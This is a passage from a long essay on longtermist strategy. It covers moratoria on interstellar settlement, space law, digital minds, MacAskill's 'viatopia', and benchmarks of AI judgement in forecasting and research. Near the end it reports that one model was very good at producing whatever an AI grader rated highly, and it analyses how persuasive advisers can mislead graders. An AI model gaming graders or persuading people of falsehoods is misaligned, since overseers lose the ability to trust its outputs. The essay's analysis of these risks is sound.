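These figures overstate the harm of delay, because settlement would remove only some of the danger. A colony around another star would probably survive an asteroid strike or a pandemic on Earth, but it might not survive a misaligned superintelligence, which could send its own probes. Settlement could also create new dangers. Ord expects that while galaxies can still reach one another, wars and ideologies in one place could endanger the rest. And a ban on leaving the Solar System would still let people build self-sufficient colonies within it, which would protect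 against many of the same disasters. The danger is therefore a strong reason against a ban lasting millennia, but only a weak one against a ban lasting a decade or two.

### People who would die waiting

Someone who cares mainly about people alive now may give little weight to how a delay affects the value of the next billion years. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a long delay in building it would deprive most of today's adults of their chance of a much longer life.

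Bostrom takes up this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. Going ahead increases her life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety and for the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. He still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

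The argument has drawn strong objections. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong reader discussing the paper feared that people would remember the comparison with surgery and forget how many moral and practical problems the calculation leaves out. One of those problems is that the woman might not want to gamble with everyone else's life, or with the existence of later generations. Bostrom wrote in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best overall timing.

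Bostrom's argument, even if right, counts mostly against delaying superintelligence. A ban on interstellar launches would not slow medical research. It would not keep today's population poor either, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. It would mainly harm people who want to settle another star system themselves. Their complaint is legitimate, but a twenty-year ban would harm them far less than a ban on treating ageing would harm everyone else. The two kinds of delay would be linked only if governments held back superintelligence to gain time to negotiate about space.

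### Cheating and enforcement

Waiting is also much riskier for a government that expects others to cheat. Suppose it values a jointly planned settlement at 120, its own settlement at 100 and a rival's at 40, and that whoever launches first gets everything. If the rival will break the agreement with probability d, waiting is worth 120 − 80d, which is better than launching immediately only if d is below 0.25. A ban that restrains careful governments but not reckless ones could therefore make the outcome worse.

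Large alliances might be able to deter others from breaking a moratorium on space settlement. According to *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when two groups race to settle the universe and each can see the other's actions, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. A small country that launched early might therefore gain only a few nearby stars before the alliance's faster probes passed its own. The alliance's threat to overtake is credible but unattractive, since carrying it out would end the moratorium for everyone.

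This result also exposes a gap in the proposal, because if the race depends on resources, a company could win it legally by taking over asteroids and building solar collectors, then waiting for the ban to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about this kind of advantage, and compare it to the expansion of Russia, which grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still benefits from the territory. An industry already established in space would have a further advantage, since every competitor would have to lift its equipment out of Earth's gravity. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest also limiting claims to resources within the Solar System, perhaps starting only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Without such a limit, a ban on leaving the Solar System might mostly protect whoever was ahead when it began.

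A ban would be easiest to enforce at the start. Ord estimates that humanity uses 12 trillion watts of power. At that rate, a one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries about as much energy as humanity uses in 13 hours, and nobody could gather that much today without attracting attention. But an economy a million times larger would use the same amount in a twentieth of a second, and inspectors would have to look for equipment that many firms could own. Hanson's fear of an intrusive authority therefore applies more strongly to a long ban than to a short one.

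AI might reduce the need for such an authority. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement and that both sides can check. Countries could also build the agreement into their automated armed forces. But the same technology could make an agreement last indefinitely, even if every party came to regret it, so a ban meant to keep options open could itself become irreversible. To prevent this, the parties could give the ban an expiry date or let a large majority end it, though either would weaken it.

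### People who care little about distant galaxies

The delay calculation assumed that value rises in proportion to resources. Many people would reject this assumption but might still accept a ban for different reasons. Someone who thinks that a flourishing Solar System is about as good as things can get loses nothing when a galaxy moves out of reach, but she also gains little from dividing the galaxies wisely. She would judge a ban by whether it made life nearer home more peaceful, and whether that was worth the cost of inspections.

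A person who discounts the future will be much less patient. If she values everything 1% less for each year it lies in the future, a ten-year delay reduces the value of settlement by almost 10%. The chance of choosing well would have to rise from 50% to about 55% to compensate, and no improvement could compensate for a delay of a century. Philosophers often reject such discounting because it implies that a person's suffering matters less just because it happens later. But governments, which would have to sign the treaty, use it routinely.

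People who expect settlement to spread suffering will see delay as a benefit in itself. They may be reluctant to let a moratorium expire, and people who want to launch will be reluctant to renew it. So groups that agree on almost nothing else can support a moratorium together, but they will probably split when someone proposes ending it.

### The law at present

No treaty forbids sending a settling probe to another star. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred states have joined. Article I lets all states explore and use outer space freely, but Article II bars them from appropriating any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. A government that claimed a planet around another star would break the treaty, but one that only launched the probe probably would not.

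Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty may be the most useful article for a moratorium, because it obliges governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. The parties could promise not to license settling probes, without creating a new world agency. They would need to define such probes carefully to avoid banning scientific missions like NASA's two Voyager spacecraft, which have already entered interstellar space. Withdrawal is a more serious problem. Any state can leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and if a moratorium had the same rule, a country could give notice and legally launch a settling probe a year later.

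Governments also disagree about whether a company can own what it mines from an asteroid it doesn't own. The United States has recognised its citizens' right to own what they mine since 2015. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to put the resources of the Moon and other bodies under international rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and it covers only the Solar System.

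In the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states agreed to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources through the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. One of the committee's working groups is developing recommended principles for activities such as space mining, under a plan that runs to 2027. Unlike a treaty, these principles would not be binding. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that states would probably make major new agreements by around 2027. Even rules about asteroids could affect how people later settle other star systems, because early precedents may be hard to change.

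### Digital minds and other hard-to-reverse steps

Creating digital minds in large numbers, like settling space, would be hard to reverse, because deleting the minds might be killing if they are conscious. Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so companies may create billions of minds without knowing whether they can suffer. People might do better to wait until they understand consciousness and have worked out what they owe such minds.

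But each year without interstellar probes puts one part in five billion of the universe out of reach, whereas a year without useful AI systems could eliminate a large part of the world's economic growth. AI development also has no obvious equivalent of a launch, because a firm that wants only to sell a better assistant might create a conscious mind by accident. The firm would then have a financial motive to train the assistant to deny being conscious.

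MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore discuss safeguards that don't depend on knowing which systems are conscious. Governments could require that any possibly sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and ask to leave its situation. They could also ban simulating a living person without consent. Such rules would let companies continue their work while reducing the harm if the systems turn out to have feelings. But some rights, such as the right to own property, could make it easier for AI systems to take power, so granting rights early isn't necessarily cautious.

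Some mistakes with digital minds are easier to correct, because a company can save a mind, stop running it and restart it years later. Nobody can do this with a person or a probe. Pausing a mind without its consent might still be wrong, but it would usually be less final than deleting it.

Technology for changing human preferences could damage later deliberation more directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own brain so that he will never doubt his faith, then does the same to his children. If the law permits this while philosophers are still debating whether it should, the children may grow up unable to take part in the discussion. Leaving the question open for them would require banning the procedure in the meantime.

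## Viatopia: aiming for a society that can find its way

A treaty against interstellar launches keeps one option open. In *Viatopia*, an essay Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill asks what a whole society would need to use its options well. He uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be like.

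"Viatopia" means "by way of this place". MacAskill thinks humanity cannot describe the best future but can say a good deal about what would help people find it. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help with most of them, and travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. But the teenager can ask adults how their education turned out, whereas no society has yet been through the arrival of superintelligence.

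### What counts as a viatopia

MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the version on the EA Forum, defines viatopia more precisely in a footnote. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

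Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 54, so it counts as a viatopia. If the worse future is worth −20 instead, the expected value is 46 and the society doesn't count. A society that is certain to get a mediocre future worth 50 meets the precise definition but not the other one, because it has no chance of a near-best future, which MacAskill later described to 80,000 Hours as one at least 90% as good as the best.

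Neither definition mentions democracy or open debate, so a dictatorship could in principle be a viatopia. MacAskill partly addresses this objection by defining an outcome as the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictator's seizure of power would spoil whatever followed can give that history a low value. But nobody alive can make the calculation that the well-informed observer is supposed to make, so in practice people would have to judge a society by simpler signs.

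The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that the intermediate period must be long, now that AI might do much of the thinking. He also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. The blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar. In both, people would learn which societies are good by living in them and moving between them, and humanity as a whole might never debate the question.

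### Utopianism and protopianism

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad even apart from the atrocities committed for utopian ideals. Plato's *Republic* and many later utopias now look dystopian, and today's designs would probably look just as bad to wiser descendants. A utopian in charge of superintelligence might program it with a favourite moral theory, such as classical utilitarianism, and then hand over control.

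Some utopians are more modest. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) proposes a pragmatic utopianism "rooted in humility and hope" and considers how advanced AI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. A utopian who aims to establish those conditions, and expects to be wrong about the details, is already close to MacAskill's view.

The other approach is to have no overall goal and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea protopia. MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always moves uphill from its current position. It can get stuck on a small hill, because reaching a higher one would mean going down first.

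Kelly's own account is less short-sighted than this comparison suggests. He wants the world to become 1% or 2% better each year and to let the gains compound. After a century, the world would be 2.7 times as good at 1% a year and more than seven times as good at 2%. He also wants people to keep expanding their options, and to build institutions that prevent nuclear war and asteroid strikes, since a catastrophe would interrupt the compounding. But he rejects aiming for a fixed destination. He thinks that every solution creates new problems, so there will always be more to fix, and that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison".

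### What such a society would need

John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. He adds conditions that would help the society steer. He calls the list provisional and does not say how to achieve the items on it, so the practical examples below are only illustrations.

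| Societal primary goods | What they might involve |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Automated industry, and an income for people whose work it replaces |
| Science and technology | Open research, except on how to make dangerous weapons |
| Coordination to avoid war and wasteful competition | Arms treaties whose terms rivals can verify |
| Gains from trade | Enforceable contracts between groups with different values |
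| Very low catastrophic risk | Screening of DNA orders, and strict tests for powerful AI |

| Conditions for steering | What they might involve |
|---|---|
| Many futures remain possible | Expiry dates on treaties that divide up new resources |
| People can reflect on their values, and want to | Education, free time, and AI assistants that challenge their users |
| Better arguments win over time | Free speech, and limits on covert propaganda |
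| Decisions help people realise what they value | Voting systems that register how much people care |
| The structures are stable | Constitutional rights that a simple majority can't repeal |

Several of these conflict. A laboratory that publishes how a virus spreads adds to scientific knowledge but may also help a terrorist. Better ways to trade can also reward threats. If vegetarians could easily pay farmers to close factory farms, for example, someone might threaten to open the worst possible farm unless they paid him too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill called such extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely distributed power and trade.

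In a comment on the MacAskill essay's conditions about reflection and argument, Wei Dai wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He again doubted that most people can reflect well on their values. He thought solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophical thinking ought to work, one so convincing that everyone accepted it. That requirement seems too strict. A society can punish fraud and protect dissenters without agreeing on what a good argument is. Doing so would remove some of the ways bad arguments win, though a sincere and popular mistake could still survive.

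The conditions are also less neutral than they appear. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that some religious believers might not want to risk their faith by considering alternatives. For them, a society that cultivates reflection already favors an outcome they don't want. Rawls's list has a similar bias, since wealth and a free choice of occupation are more useful to an ambitious individualist than to a monk.

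David Mathers, another commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The best answer is that people with different aims often want the same means. A socialist and a libertarian who would hate each other's ideal society can both want to avoid a pandemic. But they agree less as the means get more specific. Both want "gains from trade", but they would disagree about what people should be allowed to sell.

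### Keeping options open without letting people close them

The sharpest conflict is between the first and last conditions for steering. If a society keeps every option open, its people can vote to abolish elections or censor their critics, which would leave later generations with fewer options. If it makes its protections impossible to repeal, any mistakes in them become permanent.

Suppose a constitution protects open debate. Under an easy amendment rule, each generation has a 5% chance of abolishing the protection by mistake and a 50% chance of correcting some other serious flaw. Under a strict rule, the chances are 0.5% and 5%. Over 20 generations, the protection has a 36% chance of surviving under the easy rule and a 90% chance under the strict one. But under the strict rule, correcting the flaw would take an average of 20 generations instead of two. A society could use the strict rule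 for the protection of debate and the easy rule for everything else, but only if it could tell in advance which provisions people would need to change.

In a conversation with MacAskill, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours compared viatopia to a constitutional convention for a new country. MacAskill liked the analogy. As he remembered the US convention, about 40 people spent three months debating what the country should be like, and agreed mainly on procedures. They locked in a method that allowed later experiment and change, whereas a constitution giving one family absolute power would have locked in an outcome.

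The American example also shows how hard it is to separate a method from an outcome. The framers protected the import of slaves from a federal ban until 1808 and barred any amendment lifting this protection sooner. They also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, a rule that is still in force. Both clauses were compromises that helped get the constitution adopted. A convention on superintelligence would face similar demands from any governments and companies that could refuse to sign, and its concessions might last much longer.

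A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should stay a viatopia "all the way down", always open to a better idea and never adopting a final answer. This would avoid closing the debate too early. But an option that people never use is worth nothing, and some good things, such as settling a galaxy, would eventually rule out alternatives. Perhaps people could commit in some places while leaving others open.

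### Who would hold power

Mathers also noticed that the essay does not mention concentration of power or wealth. A month later, MacAskill listed four questions that he thought an account of viatopia should answer: how widely power is distributed, who holds it (for instance, whether AIs or future generations have a say), when people make the major decisions, and how they make them. He stressed the questions more than his own answers, which he said change a good deal.

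MacAskill's firmest answer was that power should be widely distributed. This conflicts with one way of achieving very low catastrophic risk, which is to put a single group in control. Humanity might be safer that way if dozens of groups could otherwise each build a misaligned superintelligence or a deadly virus. MacAskill did not think this view was crazy, but he expected any single ruler to have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. People who win absolute power are often cruel, and once they have it, nobody argues with them as an equal.

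He also explored a compromise in which a coalition of mostly democratic countries builds superintelligence together. He argued that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but that five out of five are unlikely to. If each had an independent 30% chance, the probability of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.2%. But the probability of at least three doing so, enough to outvote the others, would be 16%, and the real risk may be higher because the same technology could undermine all five governments at once. Wiblin pointed out that such a coalition might also have to shut down its competitors to stay ahead. MacAskill accepted that there was "a huge tension" with his fear of power grabs, and defended the coalition mainly as safer than a US-only project.

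How much viatopia matters depends on how hard it is to reach a near-best future. MacAskill described three possibilities. If ending poverty, disease and tyranny is almost enough, people will probably succeed anyway and viatopia "isn't that interesting". If only a narrow range of futures qualifies, people might still reach one because most of those with power come to share the right moral view, or because a minority holds that view and trades with everyone else. He thought the last of these was the most promising, which explains why he cares so much about trade and distributed power.

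MacAskill introduced *Viatopia* as the first essay in a series. As of June 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists no second essay under that title, but several later essays take up parts of the subject. One is about a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Another, *The Saturation View*, is about a view in population ethics on which extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so the best future contains a great variety of lives. If that is right, diversity is part of the goal as well as a way of finding it. But a viatopia could not assume this, because its people are supposed to be working out which view is right.

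### Could well-regulated markets do the job?

MacAskill warned against accepting whatever emerges from markets and geopolitics. Simon, a forum commenter, replied that markets might be the best route to viatopia because nobody has to define a good future in advance. In his proposal, governments would correct two market failures by preventing any company from monopolising superintelligence and taxing activities that harm third parties. He cited two theorems of welfare economics, which he took to show that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

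Toby Ord answered that the theorems don't show this. The first theorem is that ideal markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Such an outcome can still be terrible. Suppose one person has 99 loaves of bread and another has one. Any redistribution would make one of them worse off, so the division is efficient. But if each person's welfare is the square root of their number of loaves, total welfare is about 11, compared with 14 if they had 50 each. The second theorem is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if the government first transfers enough wealth. Ord pointed out that the good outcome would then be mostly due to the transfer.

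Simon agreed that he had said too little about redistribution. He still thought that markets, antitrust law, taxes and transfers were a better starting point than new institutions, since they already exist and might scale as the economy grows. This position is reasonable on material abundance but weaker on moral questions, because markets respond to what people with money already want. A company that creates suffering digital minds harms beings who have no money, so a government would have to tax the company. To set the tax, officials would have to answer the kinds of question that markets were supposed to let people avoid, such as whether the minds suffer and how much that matters.

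### Variety and selection

Simon's second suggestion was to keep many kinds of civilisation, let them change, and arrange things so that those with happier people do better. Average welfare should then rise over time. MacAskill's "morally exploratory world" reflects a similar hope that free choice will lead the best societies to win.

The difficulty is making a society's success depend on its members' welfare. Suppose that two groups of societies start with equal populations. One group treats its members well and grows by 1% a year, and the other pressures women into having large families and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the second group is about 138 times as large as the first, because selection has favored growth rather than welfare. Someone would have to restrain the second group, which would require the authority to do so and a view about which societies are worse.

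*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines other ways such a system could fail. The outcome depends on how well each society passes on its culture and how easily people and ideas cross borders. If borders are open and cultures are weak, one culture may spread everywhere. If borders are closed and cultures are strong, each society can lock in its own values, and AI might even let rulers design citizens who never want to leave. Closed borders and weak cultures could lead to general stagnation. The hoped-for combination is strong cultures with borders open enough for people to move and for moral progress to continue. Ramsahoye adds that if borders are closed, even a world of only good societies could stay varied for ever without improving.

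The barriers that keep societies varied therefore also limit the openness that selection needs. A world government might balance the two by guaranteeing the right to leave and preventing conquest, but its design would then matter more than that of any other institution. Variety is better seen as part of a viatopia than as a replacement for it.

### Would a piecemeal reformer do anything differently?

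Simon's last objection was that protopians already pursue MacAskill's primary goods. He asked for examples where the two approaches would recommend different actions. The list of goods alone does not supply any, since reformers have worked for prosperity, science and peace for centuries. MacAskill's best example is how fast to develop AI. Faster progress could cure diseases sooner, but slower progress could give people time to become wiser and better at cooperating.

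Wiblin objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, a protopian would count that as an urgent problem too. A rough calculation supports this. If advanced AI could prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, in expectation, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. So even a protopian who ignored future generations should accept the delay.

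The approaches can lead to different choices when the danger is a bad lock-in that hardly anyone alive would notice. For example, the same delay might leave the risk of extinction unchanged but reduce the chance that one company permanently controls space from 10% to 5%. The company might treat everyone now alive generously. A protopian who puts the most urgent present problem first would save the 30 million, while someone aiming for viatopia might wait. Kelly's version is harder to classify, because he also wants to avoid losing options. But he relies on people noticing harms through daily use and then inventing remedies, which doesn't work if the first mistake is permanent.

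This difference does not clearly favour viatopia. The 30 million deaths would be certain on these assumptions, whereas the benefit depends on a guess about how institutions will behave for millions of years. Utopians have often asked living people to sacrifice for a better society that never arrived, and the same could happen with an intermediate one. Anyone who proposes a delay so that people can become wiser therefore needs evidence that they would use the time that way.

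Tristan Katz made nearly the opposite complaint on the forum. He thought a positive vision of superintelligence might mislead people unless it came with a clear statement that delay is the priority. Jonas Hallgren replied that the case is different if nobody can stop the technology, and that people find it easier to work towards something than to avoid something.

In the interview, MacAskill took a position between the two. He opposed an immediate halt to new training runs because less careful developers would catch up with the leaders, and chips would accumulate, making progress even faster once training resumed. He did want to slow down or pause when AI begins to automate AI research. By then, people would have better AI assistance, governments would probably be more alarmed, and researchers could study the generation of systems just before the most dangerous ones. A protopian could support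 much of this on safety grounds alone. A protopian and a viatopian would be more likely to disagree later in the pause, once the systems seemed safe but governments had not yet agreed on who would control them.

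## How good AI advisers are at judgement, and how anyone could tell

MacAskill wanted AI developers to pause at a point when people would have better AI assistance. How much that assistance would help depends on what people ask. When they can check the answers, they can find out how accurate an adviser is and stop using a bad one. Mathematics is the clearest example. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz, who had not yet covered the proof, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it came via Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so mathematicians can accept it without trusting Claude.

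Most of the decisions that people might leave to better-advised successors involve ethics, long-range strategy or both. No program can check whether a trillion digital minds with mildly pleasant lives would be better than a billion very happy people. Questions of long-range strategy eventually have answers, but someone who asks whether a treaty on space will last a thousand years won't live to see whether the adviser was right. The tests so far mostly measure skill at easier questions, whose answers can be checked, so their value as evidence depends on how far that skill carries over to ethics and long-range strategy.

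### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters estimate the chances of the same events. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

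The scoring is logarithmic. If one team gives a 60% chance to something that then happens, and the other gives it 50%, the first team gains 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 18 points, over the second.

The professionals led by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would gain that much by giving the right answer a 50.13% chance instead of 50%. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time.

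| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots was too large to explain by luck in three of the four tournaments up to mid-2025, but not in either 2026 tournament. Individual professionals still do better than most individual bots. They took six of the top ten places in summer, including the top four, down from nine in spring.

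The choice of bots matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 lost by 12 points. Metaculus knows which bots forecast best only because it has scored them on many settled questions, and nobody has a similar record for advice on ethics.

Comparing two good forecasters takes many questions, even when all of them have been settled. In spring the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If results keep varying this much between questions, measuring the gap to within a point either way would take about 1,300 questions. Governments will decide only once whether to allow the first interstellar launch, so that decision can't provide a sample of this size.

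ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare the 2024 forecasts with those of newer AI systems, and this method becomes less reliable every month.

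In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raised a different problem, that entrants can look expert on ForecastBench by staying close to the market price. The benchmark gives them this price for some questions, and it is already a good forecast. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. There is no such market in moral theories, because nobody could ever settle the bets.

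The Metaculus questions also settle within months, whereas a government that wants to divide up the stars needs forecasts that span centuries. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo", since the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for forecasting next quarter's car sales, but it may be bad advice for the years after superintelligence arrives, if they are as turbulent as MacAskill expects.

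### Judging research

Research is useful for finding where AI judgement gets worse, because some research has measurable results and some depends on opinions about what is worth doing.

AI already does very well when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate AI wrote the code for all of them. The standard for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same scores, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate of computing efficiency is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency, but even the low end puts the model ahead.

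Choosing the problem seems to be harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad direction of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. But this method can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one that no human had, so a brilliant and original AI would also have scored badly.

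*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to measuring judgement that nobody can check. It tested whether AI can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Since nobody can carry out every proposal and compare the results, it used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard.

The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and 68% for preferences they still felt strongly about afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

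The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 26, so the best of a large group of guessers could easily match it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of working independently.

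These results are some evidence that judgement doesn't automatically improve with other abilities, since models that can carry out long and difficult projects did little or no better than guessing. But they are weaker evidence than the forecasting scores, because TASTE scores models on their agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. An AI much better than people at judging research would sometimes disagree with the researchers, and TASTE would count each disagreement as a mistake. One LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

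The 53% figure may matter more for deferral than any model's score. The specialists were judging short proposals in their own field, and they often disagreed until they had talked. If the question had been how many digital minds to create, very few pairs might have been left for testing an AI.

### Persuasive advisers

When people can't check advice, they may judge it by how convincing it sounds. That is risky because an adviser can be convincing and still be wrong.

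Persuasiveness is the ability to change listeners' minds, in whatever direction. Debate champions practise defending whichever side they are given, and a good canvasser can raise money for a useless charity. So a listener who finds an adviser's argument convincing should ask how easily the same adviser could have convinced her of the opposite.

Suppose a decision-maker thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. A mediocre adviser can convince her of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so if it convinces her of this claim, she should raise her estimate to 75%. A brilliant adviser can convince her of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so if it convinces her, she should raise her estimate only to about 51%. The brilliant adviser may know far more, but she learns almost nothing about whether a claim is true from being convinced by it.

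Training doesn't guarantee that an AI adviser will argue only for what is true. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". The model could solve extremely hard problems but had difficulty working out what the user wanted, and it was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. A proof checker exposes mathematical work that only looks good, but people grading ethical reasoning might never discover that it has the same flaw.

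### Could AI become good at philosophy?

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks there's about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't estimate when people could build them. Even if people can't, he thinks AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

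Adelstein argues partly from what humans have managed. People know plenty of things they can't verify, for example that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago looking old. Humans didn't evolve to get that question right, but they did evolve a general ability to reason, which turned out to work on philosophical questions too. Since developers can deliberately train AIs to think clearly about philosophy, he expects AIs to end up better at it than humans.

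The argument shows that people can know things they cannot test, but it is less reassuring about contested questions. Nearly everyone agrees about the age of the universe, while philosophers disagree about population ethics, and Adelstein accepts that people will dispute his examples of difficult philosophical knowledge.

There may also be things that only a conscious being can understand. An AI that has never felt pain might not be able to see what is bad about it. Adelstein answers that AIs pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless agony is bad. If that isn't enough, he suggests building conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But people would then have to decide how they may treat those AIs before getting the AIs' advice.

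Adelstein thinks current models are worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. If progress stops when they are somewhat better than the best human philosophers, he expects careful and sensible advice but no solution to the hardest problems, because the best philosophers are nowhere near agreeing on those. Humanity would then probably miss most of the value it could have achieved. He describes several ways AI might get further.

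One possibility is that AIs become good at philosophy by default, by becoming superintelligent. Whatever makes them accurate about physics and politics might also make them accurate about ethics, much as human reasoning spread from hunting to metaphysics. Adelstein isn't sure it would, because careful reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent. Somebody who starts from the premise that foreigners don't matter can remove every contradiction from his views and still believe it. Mowshowitz's description of Astra is weak evidence against AIs becoming good at philosophy by default, although working out what a user wants is a different skill from moral philosophy.

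#### The escalating ladder

Adelstein's next proposal relies on people's frequent ability to recognise better work than they can produce. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to produce AIs that reason somewhat better than the philosophers do. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would try not to mark an AI down merely for reaching a conclusion they disliked.

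The ladder could fail if good reasoning doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusions. The ideal Kantian might be exactly as skilful as the ideal utilitarian, and then higher standards would produce better Kantians and better utilitarians without settling which of them is right. Adelstein also allows that at some level AIs might become unable to recognise work better than their own, though he would be surprised if that happened abruptly.

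On every rung of the ladder, graders may mistake persuasiveness for philosophical skill. Suppose 100 candidate AIs vary in skill and vary twice as much in how impressive they sound. The two qualities are independent and normally distributed, and graders see only their sum. Measured in standard deviations of skill, the top-rated candidate will on average be 1.1 units more skilful than a typical one and 4.5 units more impressive. If graders could see skill directly, their top choice would on average be 2.5 units more skilful than a typical candidate. Skill still improves in this example, but the next set of graders may have learned to admire the wrong things, and nobody outside the process could tell them.

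TASTE gives some idea of how well human graders could do. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised agreement between researchers by 15 percentage points, so graders would do better if they talked to each other and left out cases they were unsure of. But those might be the cases they wanted an AI for.

#### Shulman's plan

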